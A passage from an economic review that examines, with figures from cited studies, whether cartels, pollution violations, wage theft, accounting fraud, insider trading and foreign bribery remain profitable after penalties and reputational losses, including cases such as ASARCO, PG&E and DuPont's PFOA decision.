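Connor and Lande conclude that penalties should be about five times as high. That figure is based on the harm to buyers, so it doesn't directly measure whether cartels are profitable. It also depends on a detection probability that nobody can check. But the finding that cartels are profitable doesn't depend much on that probability. Suppose a six-year cartel faced a 15% risk of being caught each year, or 62% overall, and an 80% chance of conviction if caught. If conviction meant paying half the overcharge, the cartel's expected penalty would be about a quarter of the overcharge, far below its gain.

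The comparison leaves out legal fees, managers' time and lost reputation, which Connor and Lande believe are small but can't measure. However, prison directly punishes the executive, not the company's owners. In a small survey of imprisoned price-fixers, which Connor and Lande call very imperfect, about half later worked for their old employer or another firm in the same industry.

### The dispute over European fines

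The European Commission can fine companies but can't imprison anyone, so the size of the fine matters more. Combe and Monnier's *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe* (2011) examined 64 cartels that the Commission punished between 1975 and 2009, and judged the fines too low. *The Determination of Optimal Fines in Cartel Cases* (Allain, Boyer and colleagues, 2011) reports that Combe and Monnier found that at most half of the fines took back the illegal gain and only one was large enough to deter. A 2013 study by Allain and colleagues of fines on 121 companies between 2005 and 2010 found that roughly 30% to 80% were large enough.

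Most of this disagreement comes from one step in the arithmetic. Suppose a cartel lasts six years and gains €12 million a year. Combe and Monnier divide the whole €72 million gain by a 15% chance of detection, so the fine has to be €480 million. Allain and colleagues divide a single year's gain by the same 15% and get €80 million. Their method is the right one because 15% is the chance of detection in a single year.

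Allain and colleagues justify the yearly calculation with a model in which members decide each year whether to stay in the cartel. Another year brings a firm €12 million and a 15% chance of a fine. If the fine is €80 million, the expected loss is also €12 million, so the firm gains nothing by staying. Members can also secretly undercut the others and take their customers, which makes the cartel less stable, so a fine slightly below €80 million might be enough to deter them.

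Allain and colleagues are right on this point, but they probably overestimate how many fines deter. They assume a 15% chance of discovery each year, whereas the comparison with Finland's legal cartels suggested 6% to 12%. With an overcharge and a normal markup of 20% each, and an ε of 1, they find that 44% of fines were large enough to deter. If the yearly chance of discovery is 10%, the share drops to 33%.

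In most cases they also used the fine before the Commission adjusted it for the company's conduct or cooperation. A cartel member that confesses first may pay nothing. Their percentages therefore describe the Commission's starting figures better than what companies paid.

Allain and colleagues also argue that a fine equal to the whole gain can deter a cartel that has lasted long enough. A cartel in its seventh year faces a 15% chance of having to hand back seven years of profit. That expected loss is slightly more than the one year of profit it would earn by continuing, so it would do better to stop. Such a fine shortens cartels but doesn't prevent them, because starting one is still worthwhile. A cartel that dissolves undiscovered after six years keeps all its profit, and one that is caught only returns what it gained.

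A simpler test is whether companies that were fined still profited from breaking the law, which doesn't require estimating the chance of being caught. VoxEU's *Do European fines deter price fixing* applies this test to 63 company fines from cartel decisions between 2001 and 2012. If cartels raised prices by 15% and lost customers fairly easily, 43% of the fines were smaller than the extra profit. If they raised prices by 30% and kept more of their customers, 81% of the fines were smaller than the extra profit.

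These figures account for the delay before a company pays its fine. A company typically pays 10 to 20 years after it decides to join a cartel, partly because an investigation takes four to six years. At the 5% interest rate used in the calculation, a 15-year delay roughly halves the cost of a fine. By then many of the managers who made the decision will have changed jobs or retired.

| | Fines examined | Share that took back the whole gain | Share large enough to deter |
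|---|---|---|---|
| Combe and Monnier | 64 cartels, 1975–2009 | At most half | 1 of 64 |
| Allain and colleagues | 121 companies, 2005–2010 | 50% to 80% | 30% to 80% |
| VoxEU | 63 companies, 2001–2012 | 19% to 57% | Not estimated |

The studies differ much more on whether fines deter than on whether they took back the gain. Even by Allain and colleagues' figures, between a fifth and a half of the companies kept some of their illegal profit after the fine. None of the three studies includes the damages that customers may have won in court.

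### Putting off pollution controls

Polluters usually gain by delaying a cost. A plant that breaks the American Clean Air Act by not installing a filter usually has to install it once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes it to court, but it has the use of the money in the meantime. The EPA's policy is that a penalty should at least remove this gain.

Atkinson (2023), in *Profiting from Pollution*, tested whether it does. He used the agency's records of civil court cases against stationary sources such as power plants, refineries and smelters, and rebuilt the four steps of the computer program that the EPA uses to calculate the gain:

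1. Take what the firm spends on equipment when it finally complies, and use an index of construction costs to work out what the same equipment would have cost when the violation began.
2. Work out how much the firm would have had to invest at that earlier date to pay the later bill, if the money earned the average company's cost of capital (the return that investors and lenders expect).
3. Subtract the second sum from the first. The difference is the gain in the year the violation began.
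4. Add the same rate of return up to the date of compliance.

In 2015 the copper company ASARCO settled a case over its smelter in Hayden, Arizona. It agreed to spend an estimated $150 million to comply with a rule on hazardous emissions. It also agreed to pay a $4.5 million penalty and to spend $9 million on local projects, such as paving a road and removing lead paint. Atkinson counts the projects as part of the penalty.

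| ASARCO's gain from delay, 2011 to 2015 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cost of complying in 2015 | 150.0 |
| Cost of complying in 2011 | 142.7 |
| Investment in 2011 that would have grown to 150 by 2015 | 118.3 |
| Gain in 2011 (142.7 − 118.3) | 24.4 |
| Gain with returns up to 2015 | 32.6 |
| Penalty and local projects | 13.5 |
| Profit after the penalty | 19.1 |

At the rate of return implied by the second and third steps, $24.4 million would grow to about $31 million. The last two gains in the table may therefore be slightly too high, but ASARCO still comes out well ahead.

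The real profit was probably much larger. The EPA's records don't include the dates when violations began and ended, so Atkinson generally counts only the time from when the agency refers a case to the Justice Department to when the complaint is filed in court. ASARCO had been breaking the rule since June 2005. It finished the work in August 2019, at a cost of $229 million. Using those figures, Atkinson estimates that the delay may have earned the company as much as $185 million.

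His method also treats the whole cost as delayed, but a plant without a filter never pays for the power and maintenance the filter would have needed in those years. Leaving out this saving makes the gain look smaller than it was.

The violation was still profitable after the penalty in 36% of the 845 cases. The median penalty was $400,000, and the median gain was $130,000. But the gains totaled $4.15 billion and the penalties $961 million, so penalties would have to be 4.3 times as high to cancel the gains overall.

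This is because the profits come from the biggest cases. In the quarter of cases where compliance cost more than $10 million, the median gain was 6.3 times the penalty, and in the top 5% it was 16.7 times. Almost every large violation was profitable. A firm that broke a pollution rule at random would probably have lost money, but one that looked for the rule that was most expensive to follow, and broke it, would have made a large profit.

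The EPA's method of setting penalties explains part of this pattern. The agency charges the economic gain plus an amount for the seriousness of the offence, but much of that amount is a fixed sum. A violation that lasts two years adds $25,000, for instance, which is five times a saving of $5,000 but only 0.5% of a saving of $5 million. This accounts for the high penalties in small cases. Atkinson suspects that penalties are low in large cases because officials have limited resources and would rather get a plant cleaned up quickly than spend years in court over a bigger fine. Officials had the legal power to ask for more in every profitable case. By the time ASARCO settled, its maximum penalty had reached about $139 million.

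Measurement error is unlikely to explain the total. The gains would equal the penalties only if compliance had cost about a fifth of the EPA's estimates, or if firms had earned just 1.1% a year, after allowing for rising construction costs, on the money they held back. The EPA's rule of thumb is 5%. The 36% figure is less reliable for pollution in general, because Atkinson had to leave out the administrative cases that account for most EPA fines. Those cases tend to be small and routine, and small violations were usually unprofitable.

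### Higher penalties for repeat offenders

A polluter can face further penalties after paying a fine. The EPA classes the worst and most persistent offenders as "high priority violators", which brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for fixing the problems. A plant keeps this status until it has resolved every outstanding violation.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes an oil refinery in Texas that had committed only minor violations until 2011, when a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. The refinery became a high priority violator. The next year it had a small release much like its earlier ones, but this time the regulator doubled the fine. The refinery made two investments in controlling and monitoring its pollution, and in 2013 it returned to normal scrutiny.

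To measure the effect of this escalation, Blundell and colleagues used records on nearly all American plants in the most polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. They used owners' decisions about when to invest to estimate how costly inspections, fines, high priority status and new equipment were to plants. Then they simulated a regulator that ignored a plant's history. In the simulation, pollution damage rose by 164% when total fines stayed the same, and fines had to rise by 519% to keep damage at its original level.

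These results come from a model that assumes owners look ahead and minimise their costs, but they show a weakness in comparing one fine with one gain. A modest fine can deter if it also makes the next one much larger, and Atkinson's calculation doesn't include the cost of extra inspections. Escalation is less of a threat to a firm that ignores a single rule that is very expensive to follow and can keep ignoring it for ten years. The EPA also narrowed the criteria for high priority status in 2014 and dropped its public watch list of plants that were slow to comply.

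### Unpaid wages

An employer who pays $2 an hour less than the legal minimum gains $2 for every hour worked. An order to repay the missing wages therefore deters him only if he is certain to be caught, and an order to pay twice that amount deters him only if the chance of being caught is at least 50%.

American federal law lets workers recover their unpaid wages and an equal sum in damages, but officials don't always collect the damages, and they can fine only employers who broke the law repeatedly or wilfully. In *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA and the NLRA?*, Stansbury (2021) used data on actual penalties to calculate that a typical firm would save money by obeying the minimum-wage and overtime rules only if its chance of being caught breaking them was at least 78% to 88%. This implies that firms that were caught paid only about 14% to 28% more than the wages they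 had withheld.

Stansbury thinks that many firms have a less than 2% chance of being detected. At that rate, an employer who withholds $100 in wages can expect to lose at most about $2.60. This is so much less than $100 that her conclusion would hold even if the estimated chance of detection were very wrong, which is much harder to say of the cartel studies.

Time limits help the employer too. Workers can normally claim only the last two years of missing wages, or three if the violation was wilful. If an employer underpaid his staff by the same amount each year for five years, and the violation wasn't wilful, they could claim only two years' worth. Even if he had to pay double that, he would keep a fifth of the money.

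The calculation covers only federal law. Some states impose heavier penalties, workers can sue, and an employer who underpays may find it hard to keep staff. Many firms obey the law even when they would probably get away with breaking it, so the expected penalty can't be their only reason.

### Drug marketing

American doctors may prescribe a drug for a use that the regulator hasn't approved, but the manufacturer generally may not promote it for that use. In 2012 the British company GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle American cases. The government accused it of, among other things, promoting the antidepressants Paxil and Wellbutrin for unapproved uses and failing to report safety data on Avandia, a diabetes drug.

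In the *New York Times* article *Glaxo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion in Fraud Settlement*, Thomas and Schmidt (2012) compared the settlement with the drugs' sales over the years it covered. Paxil had brought in $11.6 billion, Avandia $10.4 billion and Wellbutrin $5.9 billion. The settlement was about 11% of these sales, and people often cite such percentages as proof that illegal marketing is profitable.

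They don't prove it, because many of those prescriptions were for approved uses and doctors would have written them anyway. The gain from the offence is only the profit on the extra prescriptions it produced. Suppose the company kept 80 cents of every extra dollar of sales, since pills are cheap to make once the research is done. The $3 billion would then cancel the profit on $3.75 billion of extra sales, or about 13% of the total. GlaxoSmithKline lost around $770 million if the misconduct accounted for a tenth of the sales, and made nearly $1.5 billion if it accounted for a fifth.

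Outsiders can't easily tell which is closer, because they would need to estimate what doctors would have prescribed without the illegal promotion, much as a cartel study requires an estimate of the price without the cartel. Some of the $3 billion settled other claims, such as an accusation that the company had overcharged Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, so the penalty for illegal promotion was less than $3 billion.

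### What detected cases can show

Nearly all of these studies start with offenders the authorities had already caught. ASARCO and many of the fined European companies still profited after being fined, so their offences would have been profitable even if detection were certain. If only half of such pollution violations reached a court, the EPA's penalties would have to be 8.6 times as high, rather than 4.3 times, to cancel the gains.

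Only about 5% of the estimates in Connor and Lande's later collection showed a cartel failing to raise prices at all. The true share of failures could well be higher, since schemes that collapse early seldom lead to a case. Regulators also choose their cases. The EPA takes the more complicated ones to court, and these are probably larger than the average violation.

The pollution and price-fixing studies correctly measure the gain against what the same firm would have earned by obeying the rule, so the figure is the extra profit over a lawful course of action. This comparison is hard to make for street crime, because a burglar gives up hours in which he could have worked. ASARCO could put off its new equipment and earn the return on $150 million while still running the smelter and taking every lawful opportunity it had.

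## Returns to accounting fraud, insider trading and bribery

Much of the gain from accounting fraud and insider trading goes to individuals, whereas the profit from a delayed filter goes to the company. Researchers can estimate these personal gains fairly well in the United States, because listed companies must publish what they pay their top executives and insiders must report their trades. To estimate the gains from bribery, researchers use the value of the contracts won and share prices, which reflect how much investors think a contract or a scandal changes a company's value.

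### What executives gain from false accounts

An executive who overstates a company's profits may collect a bigger bonus, sell shares at an inflated price, and see the shares he keeps rise in value. In *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018) added up these gains for 499 executives at 227 companies whose suspected misreporting came to light, in cases from 2003 to 2015, and subtracted what each executive then lost.

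The SEC had brought cases against 37 of the executives, and shareholders had sued another 253 for fraud. The other 209 ran companies that had to correct their accounts but faced neither an SEC case nor a shareholder lawsuit. The study used the 100 lawsuits and the 100 corrections with the largest falls in share price.

In one of the SEC cases, the agency accused the finance chief of OCZ Technology, a computer-storage company, of inflating its revenue and profits between 2010 and 2012. OCZ's share price rose from $3.69 to a peak of $10.60, then fell to $1.16 once the company disclosed the investigation.

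| The OCZ finance chief's gains and losses | $ thousand |
|---|---|
| Bonus and incentive pay | 100 |
| Profit on shares and options he sold | 773 |
| Rise in the value of his other shares, up to the peak | 3,770 |
| Fall in the value of those shares, from the peak | −7,090 |
| Lost pay up to age 65 | −1,187 |
| Pay from a new part-time job | 212 |
| Fine and repaid profits | −130 |
| Net result | −3,552 |

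On average, the 499 executives gained $10.1 million and lost $26.7 million. The median gain was $0.9 million and the median loss was $4.4 million. But 129 executives, or 26%, gained more than they lost, even though the misreporting was discovered. Most of these kept their jobs, and only 7% were fired, compared with 39% of the whole group.

To allow for the chance of escaping detection, the study multiplied each executive's losses by an assumed detection probability and left the gains unchanged. The table shows the share of executives whose gains would exceed their expected losses.

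| | Certain detection | 25% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC cases | 3% | 22% | 70% |
| Shareholder lawsuits | 24% | 59% | 79% |
| Corrected accounts | 32% | 55% | 78% |
| All 499 executives | 26% | 55% | 78% |

The 25% comes from the 2014 draft of the Arthur Andersen study. If the figure is 35%, which is close to that study's final estimate, the share for the whole group is 47%.

### How far to trust the 26%

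The 26% depends heavily on who counts as an offender. Only one of the 37 executives in the SEC cases came out ahead. Courts had dismissed nearly half of the shareholder lawsuits, and without those cases the share who came out ahead in that group falls from 24% to 14%. Where a company had only corrected its accounts, the study assumed that the chief executive and finance chief were responsible, because American law holds them liable for the accounts. Some of them may only have made mistakes.

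The SEC cases are therefore the best evidence on executives whom a regulator accuses of fraud, and they suggest that executives who are caught almost always lose more than they gained from the fraud. But there are only 37 cases, and the SEC may pick the worst offenders or the easiest to convict.

The estimates of gains are generous because they attribute every bonus in the period to the misconduct and count the whole sale price of any shares an executive sold as profit. The proportion who came out ahead drops to 17% if the bonuses are excluded, or to 14% if the paper gains on unsold shares are excluded instead. The calculation for undetected fraud also assumes that the executive keeps the gain at the peak share price, although false accounts usually can't keep a share price high forever.

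The study attributes the whole fall in the share price to the misconduct, which probably overstates the losses it caused. A company that hides bad results would have lost some of that value anyway by reporting them honestly.

The study excluded executives under criminal investigation because it could not put a dollar value on a possible jail sentence. Among the executives in the shareholder lawsuits who had a net gain, the median was about $0.9 million. Two months in prison would wipe that out at the $500,000 a month that Connor and Lande used for price-fixers. The study does count the lost pay of executives who were fired, but it assumes that their pay would only have kept up with inflation, which leaves out lost promotions. It also leaves out disgrace.

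Executives do go to prison for such crimes. According to the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, a study of more than 7,000 alleged white-collar crimes found that prosecutors were 23% less likely to charge executives than other suspects. The executives they did charge were 12% more likely to be sentenced to jail, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

Fines were a small part of what executives lost. In the SEC cases, the median fine and repayment was $85,000, while the median total loss was $7.3 million. Klimczak, Sison and colleagues (2021) report in *How to Deter Financial Misconduct if Crime Pays?* that across all the SEC's cases in 2020, the median penalty was about $200,000 and the median disgorgement about $500,000. They also analyse a broker whose misconduct remained profitable after the penalties, though a single case can't show how common that is.

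### Lawful and unlawful insider trading

Insiders, such as directors and senior executives, may buy and sell their own company's shares if they report the trades and don't use important information that the public lacks. *The Dollar Profits to Insider Trading* (Cziraki and Gider, 2019) examined the reported trades of nearly 93,000 American insiders from 1986 to 2013. In the 20 days after a trade, the insiders did about 0.9% better than a standard model of share returns predicts.

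That advantage earned most of them very little money. The median insider made $464 a year from it and the average insider $12,000. Only 7% made more than a tenth of their pay this way, and nearly half of all the trades did worse than the model predicted.

Illegal insider trades earn far more. In *Information networks*, Ahern (2017) used court documents from American cases filed between 2009 and 2013 to trace how 622 people shared and used inside information. The share price moved by an average of 35% in the traders' favour over the roughly 21 trading days between the leak and the public announcement. In March 2007, for example, a credit analyst at the bank UBS told a friend that another company was about to buy the software firm Kronos. The tip passed through a chain of friends and business associates, who made $2.9 million in nine days.

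The median trader in these cases made $136,000 in total and the average trader $2.3 million. One person made $139.5 million, about 15% of everyone's profits combined.

The gap between 0.9% and 35% exaggerates the advantage of breaking the law. Insider trading is illegal only if the information would matter to investors, so the definition selects for trades with large returns. A tip about a merger that never happens may earn nothing and is less likely to attract an investigator. Ahern also thinks the cases over-represent rich executives and fund managers who trade large sums, and under-represent small opportunists.

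A high percentage return doesn't always mean a large profit. Cziraki and Gider found that the lawful traders with the highest returns traded rarely and in modest amounts. Frequent traders had lower returns but made more money over a year. A search for the most profitable option could therefore give quite different results depending on whether it ranks options by percentage return or dollar profit.

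### When handing back the profit is enough

American law requires insiders to hand over to the company any profit from buying and selling its shares within six months, whether or not they used inside information. Cziraki and Gider found 392 pairs of purchases and sales by insiders that were 171 to 180 days apart, and 1,299 that were 181 to 190 days apart. The average profit also rose, from $44,000 just before the six-month mark to $100,000 just after it.

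This rule only makes insiders hand back their profits, with no fine, yet it clearly changes what they do. This is probably because insiders have to report both trades, so detection is close to certain. They respond by waiting a few days longer, and they give up very little by doing so.

### How legal risk changes illegal trading

People who trade illegally also seem to respond to the risk of punishment. *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2024) covers 530 SEC investigations of trades made between 1995 and 2018. The median trader made about $95,000, and the median financial penalty was $160,000. With those figures, an offender would expect to profit unless the chance of being caught was above 59%. With the average profit of $1.27 million and the average penalty of $1.67 million, the threshold is 76%. Prison and the loss of a career would lower both thresholds, perhaps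 by a lot.

To test whether traders take this risk into account, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta looked at two changes in enforcement. In 2014 an appeals court made it harder to convict people who had received inside information second-hand. Those traders then traded more, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Traders cut back in the New York district where Preet Bharara, who had a reputation for pursuing insider trading aggressively, was federal prosecutor. The tips they still used were more valuable than before.

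If stricter enforcement deters people from trading on weak tips, the illegal trades that remain will have a higher average return. A rise in that average can therefore be a sign that enforcement is working. But enforcement may do least to deter the most profitable offences, because those are still worth the risk.

In *Illegal insider trading profitability and the legal environment*, Batten, Liu and Sha studied 521 Chinese cases from 2006 to 2018 and found that returns were about three to six percentage points higher where a province's legal system was one standard deviation stronger. But their measure subtracts the same share's return over the same days, which removes most of the value of the inside information. The remainder depends mainly on the prices a trader got within the day, so the result only weakly supports the theory.

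### Rich executives and small gains

Bhattacharya and Marshall (2011), in *Do They Do It for the Money?*, found that top executives indicted in the United States for insider trades made between 1989 and 2002 tended to be richer than other top executives. This held even after allowing for company size, industry and how much money they could have made from the information. The finding is the opposite of what we would expect if executives weighed gains against losses as Becker assumed, since those with the least to lose would then do the most illegal trading.

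One of their examples is Martha Stewart, whom the SEC accused of using inside information to avoid a loss of $45,673 in 2001. Her company paid her $2.7 million that year. If the only penalty for getting caught had been losing a year's pay, such a trade would have been worthwhile only with a chance of getting caught below 1.7%.

Bhattacharya and Marshall conclude that the economic motive is weak, and suggest hubris or company culture as alternatives. These executives may instead have thought the risk was close to zero. A prosecutor in the Enron case told Bhattacharya and Marshall that offenders "think they can get away with it". If so, even a small gain would look worth taking. This would also fit Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's findings, because people can respond to changes in a risk while badly underestimating its size.

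### Typical and exceptional gains

Gains from financial misconduct are much more unequal than street criminals' earnings, which average roughly twice the median. The figures below are gains before any penalty.

| | Median | Average | Average ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful insider trades, per person per year (Cziraki and Gider) | $464 | $12,000 | 26 |
| Illegal insider trades, per person (Ahern) | $136,000 | $2.3 million | 17 |
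| Illegal insider trades, per person (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta) | $95,000 | $1.3 million | 13 |
| Misreported accounts, per executive (Amiram and colleagues) | $0.9 million | $10.1 million | 11 |

Lawful trades have the highest ratio, though partly because so many of them lose money, which keeps the median close to zero. Law-breaking alone therefore can't explain the inequality. A fund manager with $100 million to invest will make 1,000 times as much from the same tip as a dentist with $100,000, and an executive with a large shareholding gains more from any rise in the share price than one with a small shareholding, whether or not fraud caused the rise.

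Whether fraud pays also depends on the executive. If the chance of detection were 25%, the average net gain in the SEC accounting cases would be about $0.3 million per executive, but only 22% of the executives would expect to gain anything. A few very profitable frauds make the average positive.

### What a bribe buys

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 bars companies under American jurisdiction from bribing foreign officials for business. In *Foreign Bribery*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017) examined all 143 cases that American authorities brought under the act against listed companies up to May 2013. They estimated the value of the business each bribe won, the size of the bribe and the cost to the company when the case became public. The table applies their average percentages to a company worth $1 billion.

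| $ million | Before it knows whether it will be caught | If it is caught |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the business won | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Bribe | −5.8 | −5.8 |
| Penalty and other losses | −3.2 | −50.6 |
| Net return | 23.5 | −23.9 |

Karpoff and colleagues estimate that a bribing company has only a 6.4% chance of ever facing a case, which is why the expected penalty is so small. Bribery would become unprofitable only if that chance rose to 53% or the penalties were 8.3 times as high.

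The average loss among companies that were caught comes mostly from 13 that also faced charges of financial fraud. Their shares fell by 33% when the misconduct came out, compared with 2.6% for the rest. Companies accused only of bribery still made a profit from it after all penalties, averaging 0.4% of their market value. By the test used earlier for cartels and polluters, bribery was profitable for these companies whatever the chance of detection.

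The 6.4% is the least certain of the figures. Karpoff and colleagues identified what the companies caught bribing had in common, such as their size and how many corrupt countries they operated in, then counted the other companies that fit that profile. Some of those may be honest, in which case fewer companies pay bribes and the chance of being caught is higher. It would have to be about eight times higher to change the conclusion.

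A bigger problem is that the calculation starts after the company has won the business. Some bribes fail, and some companies would have won the contract honestly. Suppose that a bribe works half the time, that the company can't get its money back if the bribe fails, and that an honest bid has a one-in-four chance. The bribe then brings in an expected $16.3 million of business and costs $9 million, including the expected penalty, for a net return of about $7 million. An honest bid is worth about $8 million, so the bribe is slightly worse. If the bribe always works, it beats the honest bid by about $15 million. It's impossible to tell from records of successful bribes which case is more typical.

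Karpoff and colleagues also calculate that the business was worth 5.6 times the bribe on average, so the officials received only about 18% of its value. They report that an earlier study by Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis, covering 107 companies worldwide from 1971 to 2007, put the gain at $11 per dollar of bribes. They say their figure is lower partly because it allows for the cost of getting caught, but the 5.6 is the gross value of the business divided by the bribe, which leaves that cost out. Subtracting both the bribe and the expected penalty gives a net return of about $4 per dollar.

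The returns above don't account for what happens to the managers who arrange the bribes. American courts sent 31 people to prison in these cases, for an average of 15 months.

### Changes in bribery enforcement

Researchers can also measure what enforcement costs companies by looking at how share prices move when the rules change. Karpoff and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Zeume, who found that British companies lost value around the passage of the UK Bribery Act and attributed the fall to the prospect of higher penalties.

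The United States moved in the opposite direction on 10 February 2025, when President Trump signed an order halting new investigations and cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. *Making Bribery Profitable Again?* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2025) found that companies the authorities had previously pursued under the act earned an extra return of about 0.69 percentage points that day. For a company worth $1 billion, that is about $7 million, roughly twice the expected penalty in the table.

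Crippa and colleagues take the rise as evidence that investors see legal enforcement as a major cost for companies at risk of corruption. The rise doesn't show that investors expected those companies to start paying bribes again, because obeying the act is also expensive and an honest company would also benefit from spending less on it. Karpoff and colleagues cite an estimate that Walmart spent $520,000 on compliance every working day. Companies with a past case may also have gained more than others because investors thought they were more likely to face a new one.

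The brief halt ended in June 2025, when the Department of Justice issued new guidelines and resumed enforcement with narrower priorities, including serious bribery and cases where American companies had lost business because of bribes. Prosecutors usually have at least five years to bring a bribery charge, so a company that paid a bribe during the halt could still be charged under a later administration.

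## Lost reputation and who bears the penalty

A company can lose much more than the fine when its misconduct becomes public. Customers may leave, suppliers may want payment in advance, and lenders may charge more. Economists call the resulting fall in the company's value the reputational penalty. If it is large enough, the total expected penalty can be large even when the fine is small. But this deters misconduct only if the people who make the decision also bear the loss.

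### Measuring lost reputation

Companies don't record lost trust as an expense, so researchers infer it from share prices using a method called an event study. Suppose the market rises 1% on the day a newspaper reports a fraud, while shares in the accused company, which normally move with the market, fall 9%. The difference, called the abnormal return, is −10%. If the company was worth $1 billion, the news cost its shareholders about $100 million.

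The researcher then subtracts the fines and legal settlements. If the company had published false accounts, she also subtracts the amount those accounts had added to the share price, because honest accounts would not have added it. She counts the rest as lost reputation.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) applied this method to all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value. The table applies the paper's averages to a company worth $1 billion.

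| Reason for the loss | Share of the loss | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the false accounts | 24.5% | 93 |
| Fines and settlements | 8.8% | 33 |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | 253 |

When a company's fraud was discovered, the company lost every dollar by which it had inflated its value, plus another $3.08 per dollar. Legal penalties made up only $0.36 of that $3.08. Suppose, generously, that shareholders keep the extra dollar if nobody discovers the fraud. If they could lose only that dollar and the legal penalties, the fraud would pay if the chance of getting caught was below 74%. If we include lost reputation, it pays only if the chance is below about 25%.

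Estimates of that chance fall on both sides of 25%. The Arthur Andersen study estimated that a third of frauds come to light, and at that rate shareholders would lose on average from fraud. But these losses are for companies that faced a federal case, and not every fraud that comes to light leads to one. *Financial Crime and Punishment* (de Batz and Kočenda, 2023), a review of research on market reactions, cites an estimate that American authorities catch and punish only 3.5% of financial misrepresentation. At that rate, the expected loss is about 14 cents for each dollar of inflated value.

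The reputational loss is also hard to measure because it is whatever remains after subtracting everything else, so it includes any errors in the amounts subtracted. If investors decide the managers are less able than they had thought, the resulting fall in the share price counts as lost reputation even if no customer leaves. One finding suggests that much of the loss reflects broken trust. The loss was larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, meaning promises no court would enforce, such as maintaining product quality.

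Published studies may exaggerate how strongly markets react. De Batz and Kočenda gathered 480 estimates from 111 studies of financial crimes in 17 countries. On average, share prices fell by 1.8% a day in the period each study examined. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find large falls than small ones. After correcting for this, de Batz and Kočenda estimate an average fall of 0.5% a day, or 2.1% over the whole period.

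The 38% loss could still be right. The review covers many lesser breaches of financial rules, and most of its estimates cover a few days around one announcement, whereas the accounting study followed each case through a series of announcements. The review also found larger market losses for accounting fraud and crimes in the United States than for other cases. But the 38% figure is typical only of serious accounting cases, so it would be a mistake to apply it to financial misconduct in general.

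### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Companies seem to lose little reputation when they pollute. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies lost market value when a violation became public, but only about as much as they paid in legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 but had figures for the fines in only 148 of them.

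*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and got the same result. It also applied the analysis to more recent cases, where share prices fell less and the reputational penalty was again too small to distinguish from zero.

The usual explanation is that people stop trading with a company when they fear it will cheat them. An investor who learns that a company invented its profits has reason to doubt its next report, but a customer who learns that a paint factory poisoned a distant river can still expect good paint. The bribery cases fit this explanation, since share prices fell far more when the company also faced charges of financial fraud.

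If this explanation is right, offences against outsiders, such as a plant's neighbours, have a lower expected penalty than equally profitable offences against customers or investors. A search for the option with the highest net expected return would then favour options that harm outsiders. Outsiders also can't protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere, so they depend more on the law.

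### When someone else pays

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose the money they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts. Suppose a firm worth 300 can gain 100 from an offence that carries a fine of 500. If the firm could pay the whole fine, the offence would be profitable only if the chance of getting caught were below 20%. But suppose it pays out 250 in dividends before the authorities act, leaving only 150 to pay the fine. If the firm is caught, the shareholders end up with 250, just 50 less than if it had stayed honest. The offence is then profitable for them as long as the chance of getting caught is below 67%, unless a court can recover the dividends.

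Bankruptcy can also shift losses to victims. In 2020, the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over a wildfire that its poorly maintained equipment helped cause. Admati and colleagues report that the fine was about $3.4 million, the legal maximum. PG&E used bankruptcy to reduce what it owed the victims, while its shareholders kept part of the company's value. Insurers paid the entire $117 million settlement of a lawsuit against former executives and directors. We can't tell whether the neglect was profitable without knowing what PG&E saved on maintenance, but others clearly bore much of the loss.

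### DuPont's choice in 1984

The chemical company DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia from 1951 to 2013. PFOA is toxic, does not break down in nature and builds up in human blood. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents that came out in lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew and what its options were worth.

In 1981 DuPont learned from its supplier that PFOA had caused eye and nostril defects in unborn rats. DuPont monitored the babies of seven exposed workers, two of whom had similar defects, and moved its female staff out of the unit. In 1984 it found PFOA in the tap water of nearby communities. The heads of its business units met that May to consider three options: stop using PFOA, keep using it but install an incinerator to cut emissions, or carry on as before. They chose to carry on, and DuPont then more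 than doubled production.

Using PFOA was itself legal. A 1976 law had exempted chemicals already on the market unless regulators had evidence of a substantial risk, and it relied on companies to provide that evidence. DuPont later paid $16.5 million for failing to disclose what it knew, but most of its payments settled claims by nearby residents. Polluting therefore broke the rules mainly in the wider sense that it would bring penalties if people found out.

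| | Value in 1984, $ million |
|---|---|
| Profit from making Teflon with PFOA | 1,100 |
| Cost of installing and running the incinerator | 19 |
| What DuPont paid up to 2017 | 100 |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 people nearby | 369 |

DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion, mostly in 2005 and 2017. Discounted at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on safe government debt in 1984, those payments were worth only about $100 million at the time of the decision. Shapira and Zingales also say that $1 billion paid in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984, but at 9.8% it was worth about $46 million. The $100 million figure is right for the actual payments because DuPont paid over 40% of the total in 2005.

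The table shows that stopping would have cost far more than paying the penalties, even if detection had been certain. The incinerator would have cost $19 million and avoided $100 million in penalties, so it was worth buying only if the chance of having to pay them was above 19%. For society, the incinerator was clearly the best choice because it would have prevented much of the harm for a twentieth of the cost.

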